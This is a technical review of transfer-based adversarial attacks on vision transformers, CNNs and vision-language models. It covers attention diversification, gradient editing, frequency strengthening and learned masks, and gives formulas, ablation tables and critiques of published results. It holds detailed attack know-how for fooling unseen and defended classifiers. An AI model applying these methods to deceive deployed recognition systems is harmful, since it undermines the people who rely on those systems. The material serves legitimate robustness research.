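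For ViT-Base, $d$ is 25, so the factors range from −24 to 26. Suppose one of 197 tokens has an attention weight of 0.5 and the others share the rest equally. A factor of 20 raises that token's weight to 0.99, and a factor of −10 lowers it to almost zero. Attention that starts evenly spread stays nearly even.

The second softmax has a large effect even without the random factors. If every factor were 1, it would reduce the weight of 0.5 to 0.008, because a softmax gives similar outputs for numbers that all lie between 0 and 1. The method therefore removes much of the difference between attention weights, as well as adding randomness. The published ablations don't include a second softmax without the random factors, so they can't separate the two effects.

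Momentum token embedding keeps a running total of the output $E_t$ of each attention module and MLP over the steps of the attack:

$$\hat E_t = \eta\,\hat E_{t-1} + s\,E_t$$

With $\eta = 0.3$ and $s = 0.8$ for ViT-Base, the current picture's embedding has a weight of 0.8, the previous one 0.24 and the one before that about 0.07. This part of the attack involves no randomness, and it averages over successive pictures rather than versions of the network. The factor $s$ also scales the gradient through each module, so this part may work somewhat like the Skip Gradient Method with $\gamma = 0.8$.

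The table gives success rates in per cent for momentum attacks with ViT-Base as the surrogate. The five chosen layers are the first, second, fifth, tenth and twelfth.

| Change to the surrogate | CNNs | Other transformers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.2 | 51.6 |
| Attention dropout, five chosen layers | 58.9 | 55.8 |
| Attention map diversification, five chosen layers | 78.4 | 82.1 |
| Attention map diversification, all layers | 47.0 | 34.1 |
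| Momentum token embedding, five chosen layers | 59.8 | 63.6 |
| Momentum token embedding, all layers | 79.6 | 78.4 |
| Both, with diversification in the five chosen layers | 83.8 | 84.7 |
| Both, with diversification in five random layers | 70.7 | 67.7 |

Ren and colleagues point out that diversification also weakens the gradient through attention, which is the effect PNA is designed to have, but this explains only part of the gain. When they deleted the attention gradients in the same five layers, average success against unseen models rose from 50.9% to 60.6%, compared with 80.3% for diversification.

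Diversifying attention in every layer makes the attack worse than using the unaltered surrogate. In terms of the averaging argument, stronger alterations help by disturbing the inherited peculiarity $b$. But they also weaken the useful part $u$, because a heavily altered network may no longer recognise the object, and they add noise that ten steps can't average away. Moderate variation works best if $b$ shrinks faster than $u$ at first.

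The fall is 48 points against transformers and 31 against CNNs. This may be because altering every attention layer destroys information that other transformers use in a similar way, which would also fit the evidence that some attention gradients transfer well. It isn't clear how much of the fall comes from losing this information and how much from noise. Averaging many more random versions at each step would help separate the two, since it would reduce the noise but not restore the lost information.

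Diversification in the wrong layers can weaken the attack. With diversification in five random layers, the combined attack did worse than momentum token embedding alone. The choice of layers mattered much less on DeiT-B, where random layers lowered performance by only 2 to 3 points. Ren and colleagues recommend starting with the first layer, adding one every three to five layers, and then trying neighbouring layers in place of each. The attacker doesn't have to identify the surrogate's peculiarities, but must still measure transfer somehow to find good layers.

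### Redundant computation

An altered surrogate can provide a useful gradient only if it still classifies the image correctly. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Computation Redundancy in ViTs to Boost Adversarial Transferability*, found that ViTs remain accurate after large alterations. Accuracy on ImageNet barely changed when they removed up to half of the patch tokens or attention weights, and it stayed high when they removed 30 to 50% of the attention heads or MLP neurons.

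Their attack uses this spare capacity in several ways:

- It sets random attention scores to zero before the softmax. This doesn't cut the connection, because a score of zero still gives a positive weight. For scores of 2, 1 and 0, zeroing the first changes its weight from 0.67 to 0.21.
- It exchanges attention maps between heads, so one head's weights combine another head's values.
- It adds some tokens from the clean picture to each layer.
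- It replaces each MLP with the average of up to five copies, each with different neurons switched off.

All four changes work best in moderation. Zeroing up to about 40% of the attention scores left the attack almost as successful against the surrogate as before. Over the same range, success against other models rose and then fell, peaking at a different point for each target. Exchanging too many heads in too many layers also reduced transfer. For the MLP copies, switching off 30% of the neurons worked best. Higher rates required more copies to compensate, which suggests that at least some of the harm from strong alterations comes from noise, which averaging over more copies reduces.

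The attack also learns which changes to use in which layers. It starts with random probabilities and adjusts them as it runs to favour changes that produce a high loss on the surrogate. A further component adds extra tokens to the input and trains them to make the surrogate harder to fool. With 400 tokens trained separately for each picture, average success rose from 54.1% to 68.3%. Averaging can't explain this contribution, because the tokens make the surrogate more robust rather than more varied.

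With ViT-Base as the surrogate, the full attack had an average success rate of 85.0% against seven unseen models, compared with 47.9% for a plain momentum attack. Part of this gain comes from the robust tokens rather than from random variation.

### Tuning the variation on other surrogates

An attacker with several surrogates can set the amount of randomness without using the target models. In *ViT-EnsembleAttack*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2025) started with four models (ViT-Base, PiT-B, Visformer-S and a distilled DeiT-B) and made three altered versions of each. One drops random attention heads, one multiplies the attention scores by random factors, and one mixes the MLP's features with a shuffled copy of themselves.

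The settings for each version come from a search that treats the other three surrogates as unseen models. For each candidate setting, the search attacks the altered version, measures how often the resulting images fool the other three, and uses that rate to choose the next candidate. It uses 4,000 pictures separate from the 1,000 test pictures. This is cleaner than choosing thresholds or layers by their success on the targets, but it requires more models.

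The attack also triples the step size from 1.6 to 4.8 and gives more weight to surrogates with low losses, so that no single model dominates. The average success rates in per cent are as follows.

| Parts in use | Transformers | CNNs |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain average over four surrogates) | 70.5 | 48.1 |
| Reweighting | 78.6 | 52.6 |
| Larger steps | 87.1 | 65.5 |
| Altered versions | 93.4 | 78.8 |
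| Altered versions and larger steps | 98.0 | 88.1 |
| All three | 98.4 | 88.3 |

Taking larger steps, without changing any surrogate, adds about 17 points on both kinds of target. The plain attack was still well short of fooling all its own surrogates after ten steps, so part of the problem was that it was unfinished rather than overfitted. Even with large steps, the altered versions add nearly 23 points against CNNs, so they do more than speed up an unfinished attack.

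This gain takes six times the computation of the plain average, because the attack runs three versions of each surrogate twice per step. Cao and colleagues explain that repeated runs help only because the alterations are random, since an unaltered network would return the same gradient each time. Success rose with more repeats, but only slightly beyond two. Of the three alterations, the MLP mixing mattered most, as success fell furthest without it. They suggest this is because the other two both change attention and so produce less varied models.

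### Random variation as a control

These attacks provide a rough version of the control that TGR's ablations lack, because they alter the surrogate without regard to extreme gradients.

The two approaches often transfer about equally well. In tests by Ren and colleagues, attention map diversification alone did slightly better than TGR, which reached 76.2% against CNNs and 77.6% against transformers. Liu and colleagues found that TGR did better than Forward Propagation Refinement, averaging 64.2% against 61.1% over seven unseen models. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, Forward Propagation Refinement averaged 69.3% over seven undefended, unseen models, TGR 68.8% and ATT 72.2%. An attack that doesn't target extreme gradients can therefore transfer about as well as one designed to remove them, so TGR's gain does not show that it has found a bias unique to the surrogate.

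None of these attacks isolates the effect of random variation, though. Attention map diversification weakens gradients and erases attention as well as randomising it, and momentum token embedding isn't random at all. Plain attention dropout comes closer. When Ren and colleagues applied dropout and TGR to only the five layers chosen for diversification, dropout added 8.7 points against CNNs and 4.2 against transformers, while TGR added 10.5 and 14.0. Targeting extreme gradients, as TGR does, was therefore barely better than random dropout against CNNs but clearly better against transformers.

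A stricter control would also match the targeted method's strength and computation, and use settings chosen without access to the test models. Attacks that cover selected image regions need a similar comparison with random masks.

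## Attacks that aim at signals shared across models

An attacker can strengthen whatever should work on all models, instead of removing what works on only one. This requires some idea of what image models have in common. Researchers have tried broad and smooth patterns, features that networks learn without labels, and responses that depend on what a picture shows. Most of these attacks use a single surrogate, so the attacker has to assume that other models share the signal.

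### Commonality-Oriented Gradient Optimization

Gao and colleagues' attack, COGO, has two parts. Commonality Enhancement changes the image before it enters the surrogate model, and Individuality Suppression modifies the gradient during backpropagation. They argue that ViTs trained on the same dataset all rely on low and middle frequencies, which carry shapes and objects, while responses to high frequencies differ from model to model. They take this claim from earlier research and do not measure it across models.

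Commonality Enhancement uses the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which rewrites a picture as a sum of wave patterns, each with a coefficient for its strength. At every step, the attack adds random noise to the current adversarial picture, computes the coefficients $C$, and strengthens the largest ones:

$$C' = C \odot (1 + \gamma E), \qquad E = \mathrm{Normalize}(|C|)$$

The attack then multiplies the result by a random mask, converts it back into pixels and passes the image to the surrogate. Low frequencies gain the most because they hold most of the energy in photographs. Suppose three coefficients are 100, 20 and 1, and normalising divides each by the largest. With $\gamma = 1$, the value used in the main tests, they become 200, 24 and 1.01. If the attack treats $E$ as fixed, backpropagation multiplies the gradient by the same factors, so more of the gradient goes into broad patterns.

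The attack's success rate depends on the amount of strengthening. With ViT-Base as the surrogate, the average success rate against five unseen transformers was 71.6% at $\gamma = 0.5$, 70.0% at 0.75, 74.4% at 1 and 62.4% at 1.5.

Individuality Suppression works on the gradients of the queries, keys and values, and has a separate version for each of two kinds of surrogate. For transformers designed for efficiency, such as Visformer, it weakens channels that seem redundant. It samples a few random pairs of channels in each layer and measures how similar their gradients are, using both correlation and mutual information, which also detects nonlinear relationships. A pair counts as redundant on a measure if its score exceeds a fixed multiple of the average for the sampled pairs. Channel $i$ then gets the weight

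$$w_i = \max\Big(0.1,\; 1 - \alpha \sum_{(i,j)\in P} \big(t^{\text{MI}}_{ij} + t^{\text{corr}}_{ij}\big)\Big)$$

where $P$ is the set of sampled pairs, each $t$ is 1 for a redundant pair and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ is a constant. With $\alpha = 0.2$, for example, a channel in one pair that is redundant on both measures would keep 60% of its gradient.

For transformers designed to learn from less data, such as DeiT, the attack weakens the gradients of extra tokens such as the distillation token, which Gao and colleagues expect to carry surrogate-specific knowledge. It multiplies them by

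$$c = \mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{\lVert G_{\text{extra}}\rVert_2}{\lVert G_{\text{primary}}\rVert_2}\right)$$

The ratio is never negative, so $c$ is never below 0.5. $c$ is 0.73 when the two gradients are equally large and 0.95 when the extra token's gradient is three times as large. The formula therefore weakens a dominant extra token less than a minor one, which seems backwards.

Gao and colleagues tested COGO with a budget of 8 and compared it with Zhu and colleagues' full GNS-HFA attack, which combines Gradient Normalization Scaling with High-Frequency Adaptation. Averaged over four surrogates, COGO's success rate was 7.2 points higher against unseen transformers. They report a gain of 2.3 points against CNNs, although their results table gives about 3.2. This difference between transformers and CNNs suggests that much of what COGO treats as common to all models is common only to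 transformers. With ViT-Base as the surrogate, COGO also outperformed a plain momentum attack by 27 points against transformers, compared with 19 points against undefended CNNs.

The ablation that separates the two halves complicates this. The table gives average success rates in per cent.

| Parts in use | Transformers | Ordinary CNNs | Adversarially trained CNNs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 46.6 | 30.5 | 9.8 |
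| Commonality Enhancement | 72.6 | 56.2 | 32.2 |
| Individuality Suppression | 62.4 | 45.9 | 22.8 |
| Both | 78.0 | 63.7 | 36.8 |

Each half of the attack helps against ordinary CNNs about as much as against transformers. The full attack's figures match its average over two surrogates, DeiT-B and Visformer-S. Visformer's convolutions may make it a better surrogate for attacking CNNs. On the same two surrogates, GNS-HFA reached 72.1% against transformers and 61.4% against ordinary CNNs, so COGO's advantage on CNNs may be small partly because GNS-HFA already did well there.

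The evidence for Individuality Suppression is weaker than the ablation suggests. With Visformer as the surrogate, average success stayed between 57.9% and 58.0% whether the attack sampled one pair of channels per layer or 50. When only one pair is sampled, its score equals the average, so a threshold set at any multiple of the average below one marks the pair as redundant, however different its two gradients are. Weakening two random channels per layer therefore worked as well as searching for redundant ones, and it is hard to see how such a small change could add 16 points. Gao and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from applying the method at all rather than from which channels it adjusts.

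Scaling the extra tokens also made little difference. On DeiT-B, the average success rate was 60.3% with no scaling and 61.2% at the best fixed value, $c = 0.1$. The main results for DeiT-B match those at $c = 0.1$, a value the formula can't produce.

Even if both edits worked as intended, they would have the same limitation as PNA, TGR, GNS and ATT, because they use only the surrogate to infer which signals are specific to it. Two transformers might have the same redundant channels, and a distillation token trained to imitate a CNN might carry information that many CNNs share.

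### Estimating bias from a picture with little meaning

In *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) try to estimate the surrogate-specific gradient directly. Their DeBias-Attack targets models that match pictures with captions. It perturbs the picture and replaces one word of the caption so that the model no longer matches the two. They reason that a perturbation computed on an almost meaningless picture must depend mainly on how the surrogate responds, because the picture has little content to exploit.

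Yu and colleagues tested this idea on CLIP with a ViT image encoder. They computed perturbations on an ordinary photograph, on random noise and on the average of the dataset's pictures, then added each to the ordinary photograph. The perturbations from noise and from the average picture lost more of their effect on ALBEF and TCL, two models that combine picture and text more closely than CLIP does, but transferred better to a version of CLIP with a CNN image encoder. The two CLIP models therefore seem to share part of what Yu and colleagues call surrogate-specific bias. Since their image encoders differ, the shared part probably comes from CLIP's training rather than from the encoder's architecture.

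DeBias-Attack maintains a main perturbation, computed on the original picture, and a reference perturbation, computed on the average picture plus fresh, faint noise at every step. An extra loss term keeps their effects on the surrogate different. The attack adds each perturbation to the original picture, computes the gradients $g_m$ (main) and $g_r$ (reference), and removes most of the part of $g_m$ that points along $g_r$:

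$$c = \frac{\max(g_m \cdot g_r,\, 0)}{\lVert g_r \rVert_2^2}, \qquad d = g_m - \beta c\, g_r, \qquad \beta = 0.9$$

Suppose a picture has just two pixel values, with $g_m = (1, 3)$ and $g_r = (1, 1)$. Then $c = 4/2 = 2$ and $d = (-0.8, 1.2)$, so the correction reverses the direction for the first value. A third perturbation, which becomes the finished attack, moves by the sign of $d$ plus its own uncorrected gradient.

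With ALBEF as the surrogate and a budget of 8, the correction raised success against CLIP's ViT version from 56.9% to 70.1% when the task was to find a picture's caption. Against TCL, which resembles ALBEF, it lowered success from 93.3% to 91.9%. One would expect this pattern if the correction removes something that related models share. The main results give 97.7% for TCL, although the attack and settings appear to be the same as in the ablation.

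The benefit also depends heavily on $\beta$. Success against CLIP's ViT version was 66.5% at 0.8 and 63.9% at 1.0, so an attacker who could not test on the target might gain much less. The choice of reference picture mattered less, since plain grey with faint noise reached 68.7%, nearly as much as the dataset average with noise. A useful control would compute the reference perturbation on an unrelated ordinary photograph. If that worked equally well, the reference's usefulness would not come from its lack of meaning.

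Yu and colleagues also compared their perturbations with the gradients of unseen models, a check that the attacks on ViT gradients lack. They show that, for small steps, the correction helps against a target if the reference gradient points away from the target's gradient. But they measured the cosine similarity between the target's gradient and the difference between the final and main perturbations, which is a different quantity. It averaged 0.0082 for TCL and about 0.001 for both versions of CLIP. Two random directions in a 224-pixel colour picture typically have a cosine of about 0.0026 in magnitude, although a smaller average can still be reliably positive over many pictures. The final perturbation also raised the loss most on TCL, where the correction had lowered the success rate. The comparison therefore probably includes benefits that don't come from the correction, such as the final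 perturbation's use of two gradients per step.

### Features learned without labels

Wu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features*, look for shared signals in ViTs trained on images without labels. They argue that labels reduce an image to one category, so features learned without them should be more general. They use two such models, DINO and MAE. DINO learns to match different views of the same image and, according to earlier research, mainly captures overall shape. MAE learns to fill in hidden patches and captures more local texture.

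The dSVA attack trains a separate network, the generator, to produce a perturbation for any picture in a single forward pass. The generator trains for one epoch on ImageNet's 1.28 million training pictures, learning to change the direction of the surrogates' internal feature vectors. The loss compares keys in DINO and queries in MAE before and after the perturbation, both from the second-to-last layer. It weights the two models equally and gives more weight to patches that receive more attention from the class token.

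The next table shows the published success rates for a budget of 10, averaged over six CNNs and five transformers. CDA is an earlier attack that also trains a generator.

| Attack | Surrogate | CNNs | Transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATT | ViT-Base trained with labels | 51.7 | 53.0 |
| CDA | ViT-Base trained with labels | 84.7 | 63.6 |
| dSVA | DINO | 78.8 | 45.9 |
| dSVA | MAE | 83.4 | 48.1 |
| dSVA | DINO and MAE | 91.7 | 63.6 |

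The full dSVA attack did better than CDA against CNNs but no better against transformers. CDA did better on Swin-B (62.1% to 59.8%) and PiT-B (59.7% to 50.5%). With only one surrogate, dSVA did worse than CDA on average, even though CDA's surrogate was trained with labels.

When Wu and colleagues replaced DINO or MAE with a supervised ViT in dSVA, the attack transferred less well to every target. Features learned without labels seem to suit this type of attack, but another attack worked about as well with features from a supervised model.

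Wu and colleagues attribute the gain from using both models to their complementary shape and texture features. Some of the results fit this explanation, since MAE was a much better surrogate than DINO against ResNet-50 (78.1% versus 57.6%) and CNNs tend to rely on texture. But combining two surrogates usually helps regardless of which features they have learned. Training the generator on two copies of DINO, or on two supervised ViTs, would show how much of the gain comes from combining shape with texture.

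Attack success tended to rise with depth up to the second-to-last layer, then fell in the last one. This is evidence on the earlier dispute about whether attention becomes specific to one model in deep layers. ATT and TESSER both assume that it does, but the keys and queries that worked best here came from a deep layer and determine its attention weights. This may be less true of supervised ViTs.

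### Assumptions that suit only convolutional networks

Some attacks shift, rescale or otherwise alter a picture in ways that should not change how a CNN classifies it, then look for a perturbation that works on all the altered copies. In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability across Model Genus by Deformation-Constrained Warping*, Lin, Luo and colleagues argue that such attacks exploit the inductive biases of convolution. On their account, attacking the copies approximates attacking other CNNs well but does little to approximate attacking ViTs.

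Two small experiments guided their alternative. When they blurred more and more patches of a picture, ResNet-50's accuracy fell sharply while DeiT-B's held up. When they filled the picture with repeats of one small patch, ResNet-50 did better than DeiT-B. They concluded that both models rely mainly on global features but that CNNs often overfit to local patterns.

Their attack, DeCoWA, therefore bends the picture. It places control points on the picture, moves each a little at random and stretches the rest to fit. Random bending can make an object unrecognisable, so the attack then moves the control points in the direction that lowers the surrogate's loss:

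$$\hat\xi = \xi - \beta\, \nabla_{\xi} J(\mathrm{warp}(x_t, \xi),\, y)$$

where $\xi$ holds the displacements of the control points and $\beta$ is a step size. The perturbation then raises the loss on the bent picture. Averaging the gradient over several random bends should favour perturbations that don't depend on exact local shapes.

Lin and colleagues report the accuracy left after the attack, so lower figures mean a stronger attack. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, DeCoWA reduced the average accuracy of eight transformers from 93.7% to 22.0%. An attack based on shifts left 61.6%, and one based on rescaling left 47.8%. These results fit the argument, but the next best attack, which left 28.8%, alters a picture's frequencies and has no obvious connection to shape. Bending may also help simply because it varies the picture more. Comparing bending with other distortions that lower the surrogate's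 accuracy equally would help separate these explanations.

### Smoother perturbations

*TESSER* combines gradient editing with a slight blur. At each step, the attack blurs the perturbed image with a 3 × 3 Gaussian filter before the surrogate classifies it. The filter's width $\sigma$ sets how much fine detail survives. Alternating stripes one pixel wide keep 57% of their contrast at $\sigma = 0.5$ and only 4% at 0.8, while broad shading hardly changes. The gradient passes back through the same filter, so it loses fine detail too.

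More blur mostly helped against models unlike the surrogate. With ViT-Base as the surrogate, raising $\sigma$ from 0.5 to 0.8 lowered average success against transformers (including the surrogate) from 83.2% to 81.2%, but raised it from 58.8% to 61.8% against ordinary CNNs and from 46.6% to 52.3% against adversarially trained ones. With Visformer as the surrogate, the same change raised the three averages by 7, 4 and 15 points, respectively. All of these versions use some blur, so they don't show how well the attack would work without any.

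The other main component scales each token's gradient. The stated aim is to strengthen tokens with large activations, which the paper takes as a sign that they contain meaningful parts of the picture. The published factor is

$$s_i = \gamma_{\text{base}} + \lambda(1 - \hat\alpha_i)$$

where $\hat\alpha_i$ is 1 for the token with the largest activation and 0 for the one with the smallest. With both constants at 0.5, the most active token gets a factor of 0.5 and the least active a factor of 1, the opposite of the stated aim. The paper's theoretical argument also assumes that active tokens get the larger factor. If the experiments used the formula as printed, the attack is closer to TGR and ATT, which weaken strong signals, than to an attack that strengthens shared meaning.

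TESSER's reported 7.2-point gain over ATT against transformers is also overstated, because TESSER's 86.9% average includes the surrogate, which it always fools, while ATT's average does not. On unseen transformers alone, the published figures give 85.0% for TESSER and 80.4% for ATT, a gain of 4.6 points. The averages are 74.4% and 67.6% against ordinary CNNs, and 53.6% and 43.8% against adversarially trained CNNs. Unlike COGO's gain over GNS-HFA, TESSER's gain over ATT is larger on targets that differ more from the surrogate.

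*Latent Transfer Attack* makes smoother changes to a picture by using the autoencoder from Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The autoencoder compresses the picture into a short code $z$ and decodes it again. The attack adjusts $z$ so that the decoded picture fools the surrogate, and blurs the change to the code every ten steps. The attack transfers better to ViTs, which the paper attributes to the decoder turning small changes in the code into mostly low-frequency changes in the picture.

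With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the attack averaged 86.5% against four transformers, compared with 72.8% for the best competing method. But P2FA, a competing method, did slightly better against all four unseen CNNs. The smoother changes therefore seem to help most when the attack transfers to the other model family, as the frequency explanation predicts.

But the attack has other advantages too. It takes 150 steps and averages four randomly resized and cropped copies at each, or 600 gradients per picture instead of the usual ten. It also treats the perturbation budget as a preference rather than a limit. Its loss is

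$$\mathcal{L}(z) = -\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[J(t(x_z), y)\big] + \frac{10}{n} \sum_i \max\big(0,\; |x_{z,i} - x_i| - \varepsilon\big)$$

where $x_z$ is the decoded picture, $t$ a random transformation and $n$ the number of pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1. If every value exceeded the budget of 16 by another 8, the penalty would be only 0.31. Lowering the true label's probability from 50% to 5% gains 2.3, so going over the budget can easily pay off. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, the attack fooled ViT-Base on 93.7% of images, compared with 38.8% for the best competitor. The paper suggests that VGG-16's features are simpler and more generic. Larger pixel changes could also produce such a result, so a fair comparison would have to apply the same hard limit to every attack.

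### High or low frequencies

High-Frequency Adaptation uses random noise to strengthen the high frequencies of the image fed to the surrogate model, according to Gao and colleagues. Zhu and colleagues reported higher success with it, while COGO, TESSER and the latent attack reportedly gained from favouring lower frequencies.

| Attack | Frequencies it favours | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| High-Frequency Adaptation | High | Random noise; edited attention gradients in the full attack |
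| COGO | Low and middle | Random noise and mask; edited query, key and value gradients |
| TESSER | Low | Scaled tokens, weakened modules and cut-off attention gradients |
| Latent Transfer Attack | Low | Random resizing and cropping, many more steps, a soft budget |

COGO's gain over GNS-HFA doesn't show which frequencies are better to strengthen. On the two surrogates in COGO's ablation, Commonality Enhancement alone reached 72.6% against transformers, compared with 72.1% for GNS-HFA, but was 5 points behind GNS-HFA against ordinary CNNs. This comparison is also inconclusive, because GNS-HFA has the advantage of editing gradients as well.

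Random variation may explain why papers report gains from attacks that favour different frequency bands. COGO adds noise to the picture and takes its random mask from High-Frequency Adaptation, so the two attacks share much of their randomness. Varying a picture's frequencies could improve transfer for the same reason that varying the surrogate does, whichever band the attack favours.

The frequencies in the finished perturbation may also differ from those an attack strengthens in its input. All of these attacks except the latent one keep only the sign of each pixel's gradient. Where a smooth gradient passes from slightly positive to slightly negative, the sign step jumps from +1.6 to −1.6, which introduces high frequencies. In *TESSER*'s examples, blurring reduced the high-frequency share of the perturbation only from about 52–55% to 45–47%.

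TESSER's tests with different amounts of blur come closest to a controlled comparison, since only $\sigma$ changes. In these tests, low frequencies work better for attacks from ViTs on CNNs, which is surprising because CNNs are more sensitive than ViTs to fine detail. Perhaps the fine detail in a ViT's gradient follows its patch grid, which CNNs don't have. The results are mixed for attacks on other transformers, so the best frequency band may depend on both the surrogate and the target.

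A cleaner test would keep COGO's noise, mask and gradient edits and change only the map $E$. One version would strengthen low frequencies, another would strengthen high frequencies, and a third would shuffle the map's values across frequencies. All three would need the same final perturbation size, because a larger perturbation can transfer better regardless of its frequencies. If the shuffled map did as well as the others, the gain would come from variation or strengthening in general. If the low-frequency version gave the best transfer only between transformers, low frequencies would be a signal shared within that family.

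Researchers could also split finished perturbations into frequency bands, rescale the bands to equal size and test each on the surrogate and on unseen models. A band that fools only the surrogate may well reflect gradient components specific to that model. COGO's premise is that low frequencies carry the signal models share. Researchers could test this before running any attack by comparing the pixel gradients of several ViTs and CNNs on the same image, one band at a time. If the premise holds, the gradients should agree more at low frequencies than at high ones.

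## The claim that attacks overfit to model-specific image regions

A surrogate may differ from other models in the image regions it relies on, as well as in the frequencies. Suppose a classifier recognises a bird partly by its head, as most models do, and partly by a branch in the corner that other models ignore. An attack on this classifier could get much of its effect from changing the branch, and that part of the effect would not transfer to other models. Some researchers consider this a main cause of poor transfer. They are right only if models depend on different regions, attacks exploit the regions that matter only to the surrogate, and this is why the attacks fail on other models.

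Most of the evidence comes from heat maps. A common method, Grad-CAM, takes the feature maps $A_1, A_2, \dots$ from one layer of a network and computes

$$H = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c a_c A_c\Big)$$

where $a_c$ is the average gradient of the class score with respect to feature map $A_c$, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The result is high where the features count towards the class. Other methods use the gradient at each pixel. Papers often call such maps "attention", but they exist for CNNs too and differ from the attention weights inside a ViT. A heat map suggests which regions a model depends on. To confirm it, someone has to change or remove a region and see whether the answer changes.

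### The translation-invariant attack

*Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (Dong, Pang and colleagues, 2019) compares heat maps from three ordinary CNNs and four defended models. Some of the defended models were trained on adversarial images, and others cleaned or altered each picture before classifying it. In the examples, the ordinary models relied on similar image regions, while the defended models relied on different ones. The paper concludes that a perturbation is closely tied to the regions the surrogate model relies on, so it often fails on defended models.

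To loosen this tie, they looked for a perturbation that works on many slightly shifted copies of the picture. It maximises

$$\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, J(T_{ij}(x),\, y)$$

where $T_{ij}$ shifts the picture by $i$ pixels in one direction and $j$ in the other, and the weights $w_{ij}$ are smaller for larger shifts. Shifts of up to seven pixels each way give 15 × 15 = 225 copies, so computing every gradient would be slow. Dong and colleagues instead compute one gradient, for the unshifted picture, and average shifted copies of it. This amounts to blurring the gradient with a kernel $W$ before taking its sign:

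$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\{\, x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(W * \nabla_x J(x_t, y)) \,\}$$

With four ordinary CNNs as surrogates and a perturbation budget of 16, the blur raised the momentum attack's average success rate against eight defences from 45.6% to 72.8%. Adding random resizing and padding raised it to 82%.

These results don't establish that regions are the reason. The shortcut assumes that the gradient stays in the same place when the picture moves. Dong and colleagues justify this by saying that CNNs are nearly invariant to small shifts, and they checked that the loss changes little over shifts of up to 10 pixels. But in a perfectly invariant network, the gradient would move with the picture. Every shifted copy would have the same loss as the original, so the weighted sum of the losses would have the same gradient direction as the original, with no blurring.

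Blurring therefore differs from attacking shifted copies, and it may help simply because it makes the perturbation smoother. Several of the defences remove fine detail by denoising or compression, and a smoother perturbation should survive this better. The evidence for this is also mixed, because blurring helped least against JPEG compression, where the unblurred attack already did best.

The 2019 paper also limits its claim to defended models. It uses a smaller 7 × 7 kernel for attacks on undefended models, on the grounds that these models have "similar discriminative regions".

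### Learnable patch-wise masks

In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Learnable Patch-wise Masks*, Wei and Zhao (2023) extended the claim to ordinary models. They call model-specific regions "a key factor causing overfitting to the source model" and contrast them with model-generic regions, which are similar across models. Their example maps for ResNet-50, Inception v3 and VGG-16 all highlight similar parts of the object, but each map also highlights scattered spots in the background.

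Their attack hides the suspected regions from the surrogate. A mask $M$ has one entry for each patch of 32 × 32 pixels, which is 1 if the attack keeps the patch and 0 if it drops it:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x_t} J(x_t \odot M,\, y))$$

Since the loss doesn't depend on the hidden pixels, their gradient is zero and the step leaves them unchanged. The mask therefore limits both the surrogate's input and the pixels the step can change.

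To find good masks for a picture, Wei and Zhao use ResNet-50, VGG-16 and DenseNet-161 as stand-ins for the unseen targets. They call these simulated models. The search attacks the surrogate using a candidate mask, shows the resulting picture to the simulated models and computes

$$\phi = -\sum_i \ell_i + \sum_i (\ell_i - \bar\ell)^2$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss of simulated model $i$ for the true label and $\bar\ell$ is the mean of these losses. A good mask has a low $\phi$, which means that the losses are high and close together. For example, losses of 2, 2 and 2 give −6. Losses of 4, 1 and 1 have the same total but give 0, because the attack worked mainly on one model.

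The search is evolutionary:

1. It starts with 40 random masks, each dropping 10% of the patches, and scores them.
2. It combines pairs of the 12 best masks into 12 new ones. Where two parents agree about a patch, the new mask copies them. Where they disagree, it chooses at random.
3. It adds 28 entirely random masks, so that it doesn't settle too early.
4. It scores the new masks, keeps the best 40 of old and new together, and repeats the process for ten generations.

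One search therefore scores 400 new masks, each with a ten-step attack on the surrogate, which takes about 4,000 gradient computations. The final attack then combines 12 masks per picture and requires further computation.

In the published examples, the dropped patches gradually gather in the background. Wei and Zhao suggest that training with labels pushes every model towards the object but gives no guidance about the background, so different models use different parts of it.

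### Learned masks against random masks

The paper's own tests include random masks, which help show how much the search contributes. The table gives success rates in per cent for I-FGSM with Inception v3 as the surrogate and a budget of 16.

| Target | No masks | Random masks | Learned masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 16.7 | 19.3 | 21.2 |
| Inception v4 | 26.7 | 30.8 | 33.3 |
| ResNet-101 | 24.1 | 27.4 | 30.2 |
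| ResNet-152 | 21.5 | 23.8 | 28.8 |
| Average | 22.3 | 25.3 | 28.4 |

Random masks supply about half of the gain, and this half can't come from locating model-specific regions. Hiding random patches varies the surrogate's input, so it probably helps much as averaging over altered versions of the network does. The true share from random masking might be a little smaller, because the published algorithm scores its first 40 masks before evolution starts. If the random-mask test kept that step, its masks were not fully random.

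The pattern is similar against a defended target, an adversarially trained Inception v3. The momentum attack succeeded on 31.4% of pictures without masks, 34.4% with random masks, 35.2% with masks learned from ResNet-50 alone, and 36.6% with masks learned from all three simulated models. With 1,000 test pictures, the attack succeeded on eight more pictures with masks learned from one model than with random masks.

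Still, learned masks beat random ones on all five of these targets, and the patches they drop are mostly in the background. These two results are the best evidence for Wei and Zhao's claim, since random variation alone would not explain either.

The search uses three extra models that the plain attack doesn't. Extra models can help a great deal even without masks, as the early tests with three CNN surrogates showed, so a fair comparison would let the plain attack use ResNet-50, VGG-16 and DenseNet-161 as surrogates too. The choice of targets may also favour the search. Learned masks add 3.9 points to the random-mask result on the two ResNets, which resemble one of the simulated models, and 2.2 points on the two Inception networks.

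If mismatched regions make transfer fail, masks should help most where the mismatch is largest. The 2019 heat maps suggest that the mismatch is largest on defended models, but the masks help least there. When Wei and Zhao added learned masks to the momentum attack on Inception v3, success rose by an average of 12.4 points against four ordinary models and 3.5 points against seven defences. This isn't decisive. The simulated models have no defences, so the search may miss the regions that matter for defended targets, and defended models are harder to fool in general.

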